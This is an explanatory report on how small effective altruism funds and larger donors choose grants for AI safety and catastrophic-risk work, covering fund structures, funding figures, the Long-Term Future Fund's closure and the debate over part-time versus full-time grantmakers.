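# How small effective altruism funds choose grants for AI safety and catastrophic risk

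## What the funds are and where their money comes from

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. Much of its early money went to charities that fight poverty and disease. Many of its donors later turned to farm animal welfare and to dangers to civilisation as a whole. The movement's reputation fell sharply after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest backers. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in this field, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the movement's aim still made sense to him but that its name had "a lot of baggage".

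A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. AI safety is technical work on the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, study how they produce their outputs, and look for ways to train and supervise them to behave as intended. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that determine who may build advanced AI and under what conditions. Field-building brings people and organisations into AI safety or governance through courses, fellowships, events and shared offices. It took a large share of the early money. When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, the field was so small that most of this funding went to talent pipelines and young research centres, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

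### One donation, from donor to grantee

A pooled fund combines gifts from many donors, and appointed fund managers choose the grants. In early 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund was one of four pooled funds in EA Funds, which was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs conferences, groups and other shared services for the movement. Donors could pay through Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give and handles their donations. Their money then joined a balance that the Centre could spend only on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants.

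A researcher who wanted funding, such as six months' salary, sent in an application. Fund managers assessed it and, if they liked it, recommended a grant. The Centre's staff then checked the recommendation for legal and other problems before paying. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) describes this division of work between fund managers and staff. The donor had no say in whether the researcher got the money.

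Giving What We Can runs the Risks and Resilience Fund, a fund of funds whose staff pass donations to other grantmakers they have vetted. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* names the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, as the two recipients since 2023. Both recipients are now winding up. A donation that arrived in September 2026 could therefore pass from Giving What We Can to the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, and then into a joint funding round with other donors, before anyone chose a project for it.

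### The case for a fund and the case against

The main argument for giving to a fund instead of choosing grantees oneself is that a fund has access to more applications. A donor acting alone tends to hear of organisations with a communications team and a network, which are often the ones that need money least. A fund with an open application form also hears from people the donor would probably never come across, such as a graduate student in another country. Its managers see hundreds of similar proposals, which helps them notice gaps and recognise plans that have failed before. These funds mostly practise hits-based giving, which means they accept that most grants will achieve little because they expect a few large successes to make up for the rest. A person who makes two or three gifts a year is unlikely ever to fund one of those successes.

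Administration is also a strong argument for the arrangement. Somebody has to check that a grant is legal, draw up an agreement and send money abroad. In 2022 EA Funds spent about $700,000 on operations while its four funds distributed more than $35 million, so the overhead was about 2%. That figure slightly understates the cost of running the funds, because some of the people assessing grants were volunteers whose employer was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025).

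A fund also saves donors time. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, advises donors on his new funding platform to set aside about 50 hours to pick projects themselves, or about 10 to decide whose judgement to follow. Fifty hours may be reasonable for someone giving away $500,000, but it makes little sense for a gift of $1,000.

Donors who already know the field may have less reason to give through a fund. An AI researcher may know that a former colleague needs $20,000 to finish a project, and may be able to judge that colleague's work better than any fund manager could. EA Funds itself acknowledges that such well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would recommend. They can also act immediately, without accepting someone else's view of which risks matter most.

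Most of the arguments for funds come from people who run funds and want donations, so an outside check is useful. Giving What We Can provides one by evaluating grantmakers. It approached eight that work on catastrophic risk for 2026 and found only one available and ready, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It plans more evaluations in early 2027. Until then it lists several other funds, including the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, without recommending them. Small donors can still give to an AI safety fund this autumn, but Giving What We Can has not examined and endorsed any that are open to new gifts.

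### The pooled funds

The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. It specialised in funding individuals, independent researchers and projects that had barely started. It gave the most early in this decade, including about $10 million in 2022. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who pays for AI safety work, estimates that it granted $3 million a year more recently, but this is a guess made without a current payout report.

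Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is also part of EA Funds and makes small grants, typically below $150,000, to new projects. It has a narrower focus and a new team under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Its first money came largely from the old fund's donors. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, the departing managers set aside about $0.9 million, a quarter of what they had left, as a seed grant. They kept control of the other $2.8 million or so to fund existing applicants and other projects within the old fund's scope.

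Longview started the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, with help from Giving What We Can. It had the most donors of these funds. In 2025 alone, 2,171 people gave it $1.5 million, an average of roughly $700, and its managers made six grants. It too is closing. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* reports that the fund granted more than $3.5 million over its life, and explains that a public fund needs sustained attention, while the firm's strength is advising major donors. That fits the bulletin's figure of over $60 million directed by Longview in 2025. Part of that money went through private vehicles such as its Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the report on those grants only to people considering giving more than $100,000.

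Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is only partly a pooled fund. Projects ask for money publicly on its website, and donors can back a project directly or back a regrantor, who uses their own judgement to grant a budget of other people's money. According to the bulletin, projects on Manifund received 234 grants totalling about $6 million in 2025 and are expected to receive a similar sum in 2026.

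### One funder's process and a shared platform

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds but has no pool that ordinary donors can pay into. The money in its 2025 and 2026 rounds comes from one man, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Evaluators called Recommenders study the applications, and a method called the S-process sets grant amounts based on their preferences and Tallinn's trust in each of them.

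The Survival and Flourishing Fund outspends all the pooled funds above combined. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations totalling $34.33 million, far above the $10–20 million the organisers had forecast. Tallinn's evaluators thus recommended about as much in one round as the Long-Term Future Fund granted in nine years. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million to AI, $2.5 million to biosecurity, and the rest to other subjects, including fertility and forecasting. The fund plans to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, but some of that will go to separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement rather than to catastrophic risk.

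Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in the summer of 2026, applies the same method to several funders at once. Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in the same community. Anyone who gives away $100,000 or more a year may join. Funders see the applications and most of the evaluations, decide whose advice to follow, and split the cost when they want to support the same project. Each funder controls their own money and can withdraw until the round closes. Funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators on top of their grants. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, by one of those evaluators, praises it as a neutral meeting place for donors that complements Tallinn's own rounds.

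Habryka published a provisional list of funding for the platform's first round, whose results are due around 23 October 2026. It totals a little over $24 million, and more than 60% of that comes from two men who were already the field's best-known donors. Tallinn is providing $10 million, on condition that others put in as much, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, is providing about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offer at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a related fund with some of the same managers, contribute roughly $2 million each, and two individuals add $300,000.

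### The scale of Coefficient Giving

All of this is small compared with Coefficient Giving. Smith reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and that most of the $7 billion it has given so far came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. The bulletin, which counts published grants under somewhat different headings, gives a 2025 total of $400 million.

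| Funder | Whose money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety only | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351M | Over $1B expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $34.3M recommended | $20–40M planned |
| Lightcone Commons | Several large donors and funds | Not yet open | $15–25M expected in first round |
| Manifund | Many donors, some through regrantors | About $6M | About $6M expected |
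| Long-Term Future Fund | Public donors; earlier also Open Philanthropy | About $3M, year uncertain | Closed in August |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Over 2,000 mostly small donors | $1.5M received | Final round late in the year |
| Transformative AI Fund | Public donors and a seed grant | Not yet open | About $1M to start |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund has granted in its entire history. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is larger than all the rounds the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced since 2019 combined. Those rounds total about $146 million, based on the figures in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 results. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving has about 70 full-time people working on AI safety, and the Long-Term Future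 Fund has one.

The small funds justify themselves by making grants that a funder as large as Coefficient Giving tends to pass over. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research and less often through applications, and a request for $25,000 takes nearly as much work to assess as one for $2.5 million. For somebody starting out, the smaller grant may determine whether they can run a pilot. Speed used to be another argument for the small funds, but that argument has weakened. Coefficient Giving says it approved a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

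### Dependence on Open Philanthropy, and the separation of 2023

For several years, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the best-known small fund, were closely linked through money and people. In the year before they separated, Open Philanthropy supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget and paid the whole operations budget of EA Funds. Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later, keeping both roles. Max Daniel also worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that pays for projects within the movement. Claire Zabel supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds.

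An applicant rejected by Open Philanthropy might well wonder how independent the Long-Term Future Fund's assessment would be. That independence mattered more after FTX failed, ending the FTX Future Fund, which had briefly been another large source of grants. A project that Open Philanthropy disliked then had fewer other funders to approach, and the project's staff had more reason to avoid criticizing Open Philanthropy.

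In mid-2023 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy agreed to separate. Both chairs would step down, and EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair one of its funds while working at Open Philanthropy. Parikh would take advice from a different board member. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match, under which it would add $2 to every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

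The Long-Term Future Fund's managers believed they could spend $1 million a month on projects above their funding bar, the lowest score at which they would still make a grant. They expected $120,000 a month from the public, which the match would triple to $360,000, leaving them $640,000 a month short. Another $213,000 a month in public gifts, also matched, would have closed the gap. By 21 December 2023, donors had used up the fund's whole match, which implies they gave at least $1.75 million in under five months, more than twice the expected pace. By then, the EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match.

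Zabel explained that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the money for its 2:1 match on other grants in the same area anyway. A $1 donation therefore mostly gave the fund's managers, instead of Open Philanthropy, control over $2 already likely to go to the field, which was the purpose of the scheme. She added that nobody should take the match as a strong endorsement of the funds. The terms also excluded gifts from other very large funders, because a second dominant donor would have recreated the dependence that the scheme was supposed to end.

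Supporters liked the idea of a field with more than one centre of power. Some wanted a fuller separation, because the new rule applied only to chairs and still let ordinary fund managers work for both organisations. Others asked what would change in the choice of grants. Parikh replied that he would not set out to oppose Open Philanthropy's views, though he expected some decisions to differ.

The harshest comment came from a long-standing donor, who said the two funds had looked like a pot of money for the friends of Open Philanthropy and its allies. The donor added that this impression might be out of date, or might fit the infrastructure fund better, and complained separately that the movement preferred like-minded people to outside experts on airborne disease. When a member of EA Funds' staff asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected ones, the donor declined to argue over particular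 grants in public. The criticism was therefore not backed by specific examples, but the overlap of staff and money that prompted it was real, and EA Funds had described it openly.

### The merger of 2025

By 2025 Open Philanthropy no longer paid for any of EA Funds' grants, though it still covered operating costs. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of both EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), was winding down, so each needed a new legal home, and they chose to share one. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gives a practical reason for this choice. EA Funds moved more than $10 million a year across several countries with two full-time employees and some part-time contractors, and its leaders doubted that it would do as well alone. CEA had lawyers, accountants and an operations team.

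In the announcement, the Centre's leaders admitted that they could not entirely rule out bias against projects that compete with the Centre's own programmes, which might now find it harder to get a grant from a fund inside the Centre. They promised to keep each fund's donations separate and to leave recommendations to the fund managers. Because of the change, EA Funds processed no new grant recommendations in June and July 2025. Parikh and his colleagues had given up one powerful patron in 2023, and their move into a larger institution two years later bears on why they left in 2026.

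### Timeline

- **2017:** The Centre for Effective Altruism launches EA Funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund.
- **2019:** The Survival and Flourishing Fund holds its first S-process round and distributes $2 million.
- **2020:** EA Funds and the Centre begin to operate separately under the same parent charity.
- **August 2022:** Longview opens what becomes the Emerging Challenges Fund.
- **November 2022:** FTX collapses, and the FTX Future Fund shuts down.
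- **Mid-2023:** EA Funds and Open Philanthropy announce their separation and the 2:1 match.
- **July 2025:** Target date for EA Funds to rejoin the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- **August 2026:** The Long-Term Future Fund closes, and the Transformative AI Fund opens.

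## Choosing who decides: part-time specialists or full-time staff

A fund's organisers first have to choose whose judgement to rely on. An AI safety researcher can often tell a promising research plan from a confused one, but has another job and may leave an application unread for weeks. A full-time grantmaker can usually answer sooner but has less recent experience of the work applicants propose. The Long-Term Future Fund relied mainly on specialists with other jobs until it closed in August 2026. Full-time staff at EA Funds run its successor.

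### From one manager to a part-time committee

At first a single manager made the fund's decisions. In autumn 2018 CEA appointed a committee of five, hoping that more people would find more candidates, examine them more carefully and have time to write up their reasons. CEA's staff also wanted more people in the movement to learn grantmaking. They worried most that a committee might fail to agree, so they let each fund's team try its own way of reaching decisions.

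One commenter asked what qualified the new committee to judge research. Matt Fallshaw, its first chair, replied that he had followed the field for more than ten years and had chosen his colleagues for their intelligence, knowledge and connections. He promised to consult outside experts when the committee knew too little to assess a grant. The commenter objected that nobody should fund a vaccine project merely because they like its aim, and that only a researcher in that field can judge whether the methods could work and whether another team is already working on a related problem. Working AI safety researchers, including Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, later joined the committee, but those two had left by mid-2023.

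When Asya Bergal joined the fund in June 2020, five managers handled three rounds a year, with about 50 applications and $450,000 in grants per round. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. The fund asked for at least five hours and often got less. Fixed rounds suited people with other jobs, because they could plan for a busy stretch and then return to those jobs.

### What happened when applications quadrupled

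As chair from 2021, Bergal replaced the rounds with a year-round application form. She believed this gave the fund much better grants to choose from, because it now received applications from people shut out by other grantmakers' deadlines or narrower programmes. It also created far more work. Bergal (2023) reported an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023. The table compares her annual totals with those in *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which was published after she stepped down.

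| Period | Applications | Grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | About $1.3M |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | About $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 paid | About $5.4M |

Six managers who each work five hours a week have 30 hours between them, which is less than one full-time job. At 90 applications a month, a rough calculation gives them under an hour and a half for each one, including calls with the applicant and discussion with colleagues. The managers saved some time by rejecting weak applications without a full assessment. The acceptance rates in *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, imply that they did this with about a quarter of applications.

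The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, while the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. These figures cover different periods, and Bergal warned that the mean was unstable, but the size of the gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited for months. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 reported sending two emails over four months and getting no reply. The fund's team apologised for missing the emails.

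Some applicants waited because of a lack of money, and faster assessment would not have helped them. In 2023 the managers put on hold about 40% of the grants that would otherwise have cleared their funding bar, because they did not know how much they could raise.

### Bergal's diagnosis

Bergal stepped down in mid-2023 and published an account of what had gone wrong. She accepted much of the blame, as the person most responsible for the rise in applications, but thought the fund's structure was the underlying problem. The managers had other jobs and no formal line manager at the fund, so it was hard to count on anyone, herself included, to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. The year-round application form made this worse by replacing three shared deadlines with hundreds of individual ones. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, each decision mattered more because the field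 had less money, and dealing with the aftermath took up nearly all of one manager's time.

The chair's job had also grown. By 2023 only one manager assessed most applications, and Bergal was the second reader. She also assigned the applications and tracked the deadlines. She could not work longer hours, partly because she had agreed with her employer, Open Philanthropy, on how much time she would give the fund. Turnover added to her work because a new manager's assessments took her much more time than an experienced manager's. Managers who had once argued over grants together now mostly worked alone, and she suspected they enjoyed the work less.

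She had no particular reason to think the grants had got worse. A former fund manager was less sure, and recalled that busy managers found it easier to fund individuals, because assessing a new organisation with a large budget takes much longer than assessing one person who wants a salary. Managers tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion for bigger requests and on personal networks for individuals. The average grant was about $35,000 in the year to March 2023, but this cannot confirm one insider's recollection, because the fund had also set out to make small grants to individuals.

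### Why it was hard to hire more managers

Adding managers was the obvious remedy, but the fund struggled to find them, especially in technical AI safety. The people it most wanted were busy with the research it hoped to support. Bergal recruited half-heartedly because she was not convinced that good researchers should give up hours of research to read applications, though some of her colleagues disagreed.

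Bergal had tried using less expert managers, and found that it could take up more of her time. A weaker manager might reject an excellent project or miss a reason why a grant could do harm, and she could not spot either mistake from a short summary. She then had to read the whole application herself, which slowed what was already the slowest part of the process. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, drew a similar lesson and became less keen to hire people who only just met the standard for a fund manager, and keener to create junior posts with proper supervision.

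One commenter pointed out that the FTX Future Fund and Manifund had recruited part-time grantmakers easily. Bergal replied that those people were regrantors, who could fund whatever excited them when they had time, while her managers had to work through whatever applications came in every week. Gleave had left Bergal's fund and become a regrantor at Manifund, which suggests that some experts were willing to give away money but did not want to review a steady flow of applications.

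SoGive, a small charity research group, said it divided the work differently in its own grants programme. Junior staff took notes on calls with applicants and gave a first opinion, more experienced staff reviewed the applications, and the most expert people advised at key moments. When a junior assessor wanted to reject an application, a senior colleague rarely wanted to revive it. SoGive also gave every applicant feedback. Parikh doubted that the method would scale, since he recalled SoGive having 26 applicants while his fund had about 1,000 a year. His objection is reasonable for the calls and feedback but weaker for the first screening, where junior help would save more time as applications increased. He also reported that using assistant managers at the EA Infrastructure Fund had generally worked well.

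Bergal also considered appointing a full-time chair, having a group of senior managers share the second reading, returning to fixed rounds, and splitting the fund into independent regrantors. She spent her remaining time as chair on hiring and left any larger change to her successor.

### The search for a full-time chair

The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) advertised for a full-time chair that autumn, at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. Its median response time was then 28 days, though some replies took much longer, and the fund acknowledged in the advert that having only part-time managers made it less reliable. On strategy, the managers had not agreed how far to concentrate on AI or whether to be more openly hostile to the interests of the large AI companies, and a chair would have the time and authority to decide.

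The job advert described an imaginary day in the role. An applicant has written to say that a decision is more urgent than the form suggested, but nobody has answered for three days because the lead evaluator is on holiday. The chair spends 40 minutes reading the evaluator's notes and some of the applicant's work, scoring the application and sending it to the other managers for a vote. The chair then spends 20 minutes working out how to prevent similar delays. A committee of part-timers can handle the urgent application if somebody notices the email, but working out how to prevent future delays is more likely to wait until everyone has time.

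Candidates faced interviews, paid test tasks and a three-month trial. The search does not appear to have produced an outside chair, since Zhang and Parikh's report on the fund's next eleven months lists Parikh as chair. He was already the only full-time employee of EA Funds, so he now had two demanding jobs, and applications were still arriving at 75 a month.

The merger with CEA in 2025 revived the idea of full-time grantmakers. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* included plans to hire more of them to set strategy and to assess more grants with greater care. Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026 and concluded within three months that every fund needed a full-time leader. He thought that part-time managers had useful expertise and contacts, but that strategy, fundraising and communication suffered when they were nobody's main job. He acknowledged that some applicants had waited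 too long.

CEA then advertised for somebody to lead a new version of the Long-Term Future Fund, probably under a new name. It had therefore chosen full-time leadership before the old managers announced their departure. Parikh has described the closure as a decision he and his colleagues made, and it may well have been, but CEA was already recruiting a new leader when they made it.

### Why the managers closed the fund

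In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, Parikh defended the part-time model while ending it. He believes the AI safety field most needs people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked and act on them quickly. Many people in the field expect employees of AI companies to give away billions of dollars and worry that there are too few grantmakers to handle the money, but Parikh thinks more hours of assessment would not solve the main problem.

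He argues that full-time grantmakers seldom develop the "deep" views this requires, because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. Without many years of earlier experience, they rarely understand any one area well enough to back an idea that their peers consider foolish or unimportant. They also find it hard to change direction, because they have made commitments to a community of grantees and must seek out information that a working researcher comes across every day. The fund had therefore deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded.

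The argument is plausible, but Parikh offers no comparison of grants to support it. A specialist's deep knowledge covers a narrow area, while an open fund receives applications on everything from policy research to online videos. A single manager usually assessed each application, so applicants benefited from that knowledge only if the right manager picked up their application and had time to read it. Parikh also concedes that the kind of small grants his fund specialised in benefit from people who work on them full time. His case is therefore stronger for large, unconventional grants than for a newcomer's first $25,000.

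He gave other reasons for leaving. The managers had work they considered more valuable, such as Oliver Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. Some of the grants Parikh liked best were legally awkward for CEA, and he had begun to change which grants he would consider to suit his host. The fund had also become less necessary. In 2017 few others paid for AI safety work, but by 2026 several funders were making large numbers of grants for research, policy and career changes.

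Parikh did not let the new team use the fund's name, because he thought its reputation belonged to the people who had made its decisions. With a new name, donors would know to judge the new managers on their own record. The old managers also kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money and gave about $0.9 million to the new fund. Parikh argued that donors had trusted particular people, so those people should spend most of what was left.

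Most of the $2.8 million is going through the first round of Lightcone Commons, in which Parikh and Habryka are taking part, and the rest will go to people who had already applied. Lowe Lundin, who leads the new fund, can recommend grants from this money, but the old managers make the final decisions. Lightcone waived its usual fees, which would have been about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution.

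### The case for a full-time team

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day the closure became public. Its main argument for full-time staff is that people starting a project need a fast, dependable answer. Someone who cannot find out whether a grant is coming may take a safe job or begin a doctorate instead of starting the project. EA Funds also wants to help grantees with introductions and warn them of common mistakes, and it promises regular public reports. All of this takes steady attention, which the old fund lacked.

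The team was still small at launch, and Lundin was the only member whose main job was the new fund's grants. EA Funds was recruiting an associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking, and was close to hiring someone to run operations for all four of its funds, which Watine oversees. Parikh agreed to advise, so the fund still has some access to the experience it replaced.

EA Funds bases much of its confidence in full-time staff on its Animal Welfare Fund, which gained a full-time leader, Karolina Sarek, and then a larger staff. EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund* reports that the fund raised $10 million in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, and recommended 54 grants worth $5.39 million over about a year. The fund's managers now write down what would count as success or failure before they make a grant. Donors' growing interest in animal welfare may explain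 part of the increase in fundraising. That increase does not show that full-time staff choose better grants, and the fund gives no response times that would show whether they answer applicants faster.

The two funds also face different workloads. The Animal Welfare Fund has the equivalent of 3.5 full-time grantmakers, according to EA Funds, and decided on 134 applications in the second half of 2025, despite a pause in July. That is roughly 75 applications per person per year. If the Transformative AI Fund received as many applications as its predecessor did in 2023, Lundin and one associate would each face about 450 a year, or about two every working day. The fund's narrower scope and the growth of other funders may reduce that number. If they do not, the two full-time staff could also soon have a long backlog.

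Staff also cost money. CEA advertised the job of head of the fund with a package of $157,435 in the United States. That equals about a sixth of the new fund's $1 million in starting money, though it may come from a different budget. For a fund that gives away $10 million a year, the same package would equal less than 2% of its annual grants.

### How Longview and Founders Pledge decide

Two other organisations have used paid staff for years, but they make fewer, larger grants. Longview Philanthropy entered 2026 with six grantmakers working on AI and four on nuclear weapons. These grantmakers follow developments in their area, look for work that nobody is paying for, and investigate organisations that might do it. They assess how much a project would reduce catastrophic risk, its budget and record, and the chance that someone else would fund it anyway. If no suitable project exists, they can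 publish a request for proposals with the money already available. They can act on urgent cases within days.

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund made only six grants in 2025, so its staff had far more time for each decision than the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did. Longview's staff can also support riskier or confidential work through its private funds, because only donors receive those funds' reports.

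A staff-led fund can still depend heavily on one person's outlook. Longview's Digital Sentience Fund pays for work on whether AI systems could have experiences and how people should treat them if so. More hours of investigation would not settle one disagreement about its strategy. An outside commenter who endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund expected the sentience fund to spend money on loosely aimed research and recruitment, and thought it should instead work backwards from the long-term outcome it wants. The fund's manager replied that the long-term outcome was the goal, and that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to reach it.

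Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, publishes more of its reasoning about particular grants. Its staff identify a gap in the field, then look for organisations that could fill it. In early 2026 they saw that the European Union's AI Office would gain the power on 2 August to enforce safety rules, but lacked the capacity to test whether AI models manipulate people. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains how this led Founders Pledge to grant $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research group that was developing such tests for the Office, and $200,000 to a six-month task force at Apart Research. Another $63,000 went to a project that makes test results comparable between companies.

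The second gap the staff identified was in the institutions that would use the results. They gave $100,000 to a British think tank to defend the UK's AI safety work against waning political support, and $301,600 to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organisations. The five grants total about $1.16 million, including $200,000 that Founders Pledge members donated directly towards the two largest testing grants. Readers can check whether the reasons make sense, but they cannot see which other projects the staff considered or who settles a disagreement, so they have little basis for judging whether these were the best five available.

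This approach works well when the staff already understand the problem. EA Funds argues that an open form can turn up projects that no funder would have thought to request, and it expects some of its best grants to come that way. An open form also brings in hundreds of weak or unfamiliar proposals. The experience of Longview and Founders Pledge is therefore weak evidence about whether full-time staff can keep up with such a form, something the old fund's managers failed to do.

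### Comparing the two models

Speed is the easiest thing to compare, provided that EA Funds measures it properly. It once reported mean decision times, across all its funds, of 14 days for applications received in the past 30 days and 25 days for those received in the past 90. Such figures can make a slow fund look faster than it is, because nobody who applied within the past 30 days can have waited longer than that. A better method would track everyone who applied in a given month until they all had an answer. EA Funds could then report how long it took to answer half, three-quarters and nine-tenths of them, and how many urgent applicants heard before their deadlines.

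No such figures existed for the Transformative AI Fund by early October 2026. At the launch, EA Funds declined to promise a response time and warned that the first few months would be slower than normal. It plans to publish the fund's first quarterly report before the end of the year and has asked donors to judge the fund by its reports. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for only 20 grants of $50,000, so the early figures will be more useful for judging its speed than its choices.

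The quality of those choices will take longer to judge, but the handover offers an unusual chance to compare the two teams. The old managers are still deciding on existing applications and may pass promising ones to Lundin's team if the applicant agrees, even after turning them down. Both groups will therefore assess some of the same people. If each group recorded its scores before talking to the other, an outside reviewer could look back in two or three years at the projects they disagreed on. Projects that one team funded after the other declined them would be the most informative, because they would show whether the specialists had seen something the full-time staff missed, or the reverse. The sample would be small, and the old managers might refer only the applications they already liked. Neither group has announced plans for such a comparison.

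## Setting the scope and inviting applications: what the grants pay for

A fund can choose only among projects it knows about, so how it finds them affects which ones it funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects applications by a deadline and compares them together. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at any time, as the Long-Term Future Fund did from 2021. Longview and Founders Pledge mostly look for projects themselves.

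### Three ways of finding projects

For its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 22 April and planned to announce recommendations in September. Evaluators who read all the applications together can notice that four teams are proposing the same work, or that a request which looked good alone is weaker than others. But a round takes six to eight months. A team that thought of its project in May 2026 had missed the deadline and, if the next round keeps the same calendar, will wait until September 2027 for an answer. Speculation grants, which one person can approve before a round ends, shorten the wait for some applicants.

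These rounds also suit people who already belong to an organisation. The fund cannot support an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money for them. It therefore tends to miss newcomers without an institution and opportunities that last only a few weeks. Lightcone Commons also works in rounds but sets fewer conditions. Individuals can apply by answering four questions, and some urgent projects can get money early, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

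An application form that is always open suits people whose plans change quickly. EA Funds argues that some projects will not happen at all unless money arrives fast. But people who have never heard of the fund, or who assume they would not qualify, still won't apply. Managers may also overlook work that nobody has proposed. They could read a hundred applications for training courses without learning that nobody is testing whether AI models manipulate people.

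An open invitation can also reward applicants for claiming to share the fund's aims. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, an account of the fund's grants in late 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues describe a $250,000 grant for a four-year biology degree at the University of California San Diego. The applicant hoped to work on catastrophic biological risks and had a good reference from a researcher in that field. Bergal approved the grant but worried that offering to pay for undergraduate degrees was unusually likely to attract people who pretend to be interested in a cause.

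Funders who look for projects themselves can start from a gap in the field. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* says, "When these projects don't exist, we create them." In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a committee that makes grants on its own initiative, without receiving proposals. This method tends to miss ideas the staff have not thought of and people they have not met. Longview Philanthropy narrowed its Emerging Challenges Fund further by designing it for "effective, legible work", which a member of the public could understand and support, so strange ideas and confidential projects were a poor fit.

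A funder can also choose a subject and invite anyone to compete. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and promises final decisions within eight weeks. This gives outsiders a fair chance, but only if they want to work on the chosen subject.

### What the money buys

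The Long-Term Future Fund usually paid for a particular person to do a particular thing for some months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly always recommends general support, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit. The fund publishes an amount for each recipient, and the figures below, from its 2025 round, include any part that the recipient must match with other donations.

Technical safety grants pay for anything from a few months of one person's time to the budget of a research group. In late 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $14,125 to a researcher working under a pseudonym to build a tool showing what the parts of a neural network do. It also gave $250,000 for Philip Thomas, a professor, to hire a software developer to write a library of "Seldonian" algorithms, which are machine learning methods designed to keep unsafe or unfair behaviour within set limits. Evan Hubinger,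 the lead evaluator, liked the general approach more than the existing algorithms and worried mainly that Thomas had little experience managing engineers. Four years later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own.

Governance and policy grants mostly go to organisations that already have access to officials. The largest item in the Emerging Challenges Fund's 2024 list was $733,000 in emergency support for six European civil society groups working on the European Union's AI Act. The fund also gave $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025, but $696,000 of that was a pledge to match other donations at 25 cents per dollar. To claim the full match, the Centre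 had to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere by the end of September 2026.

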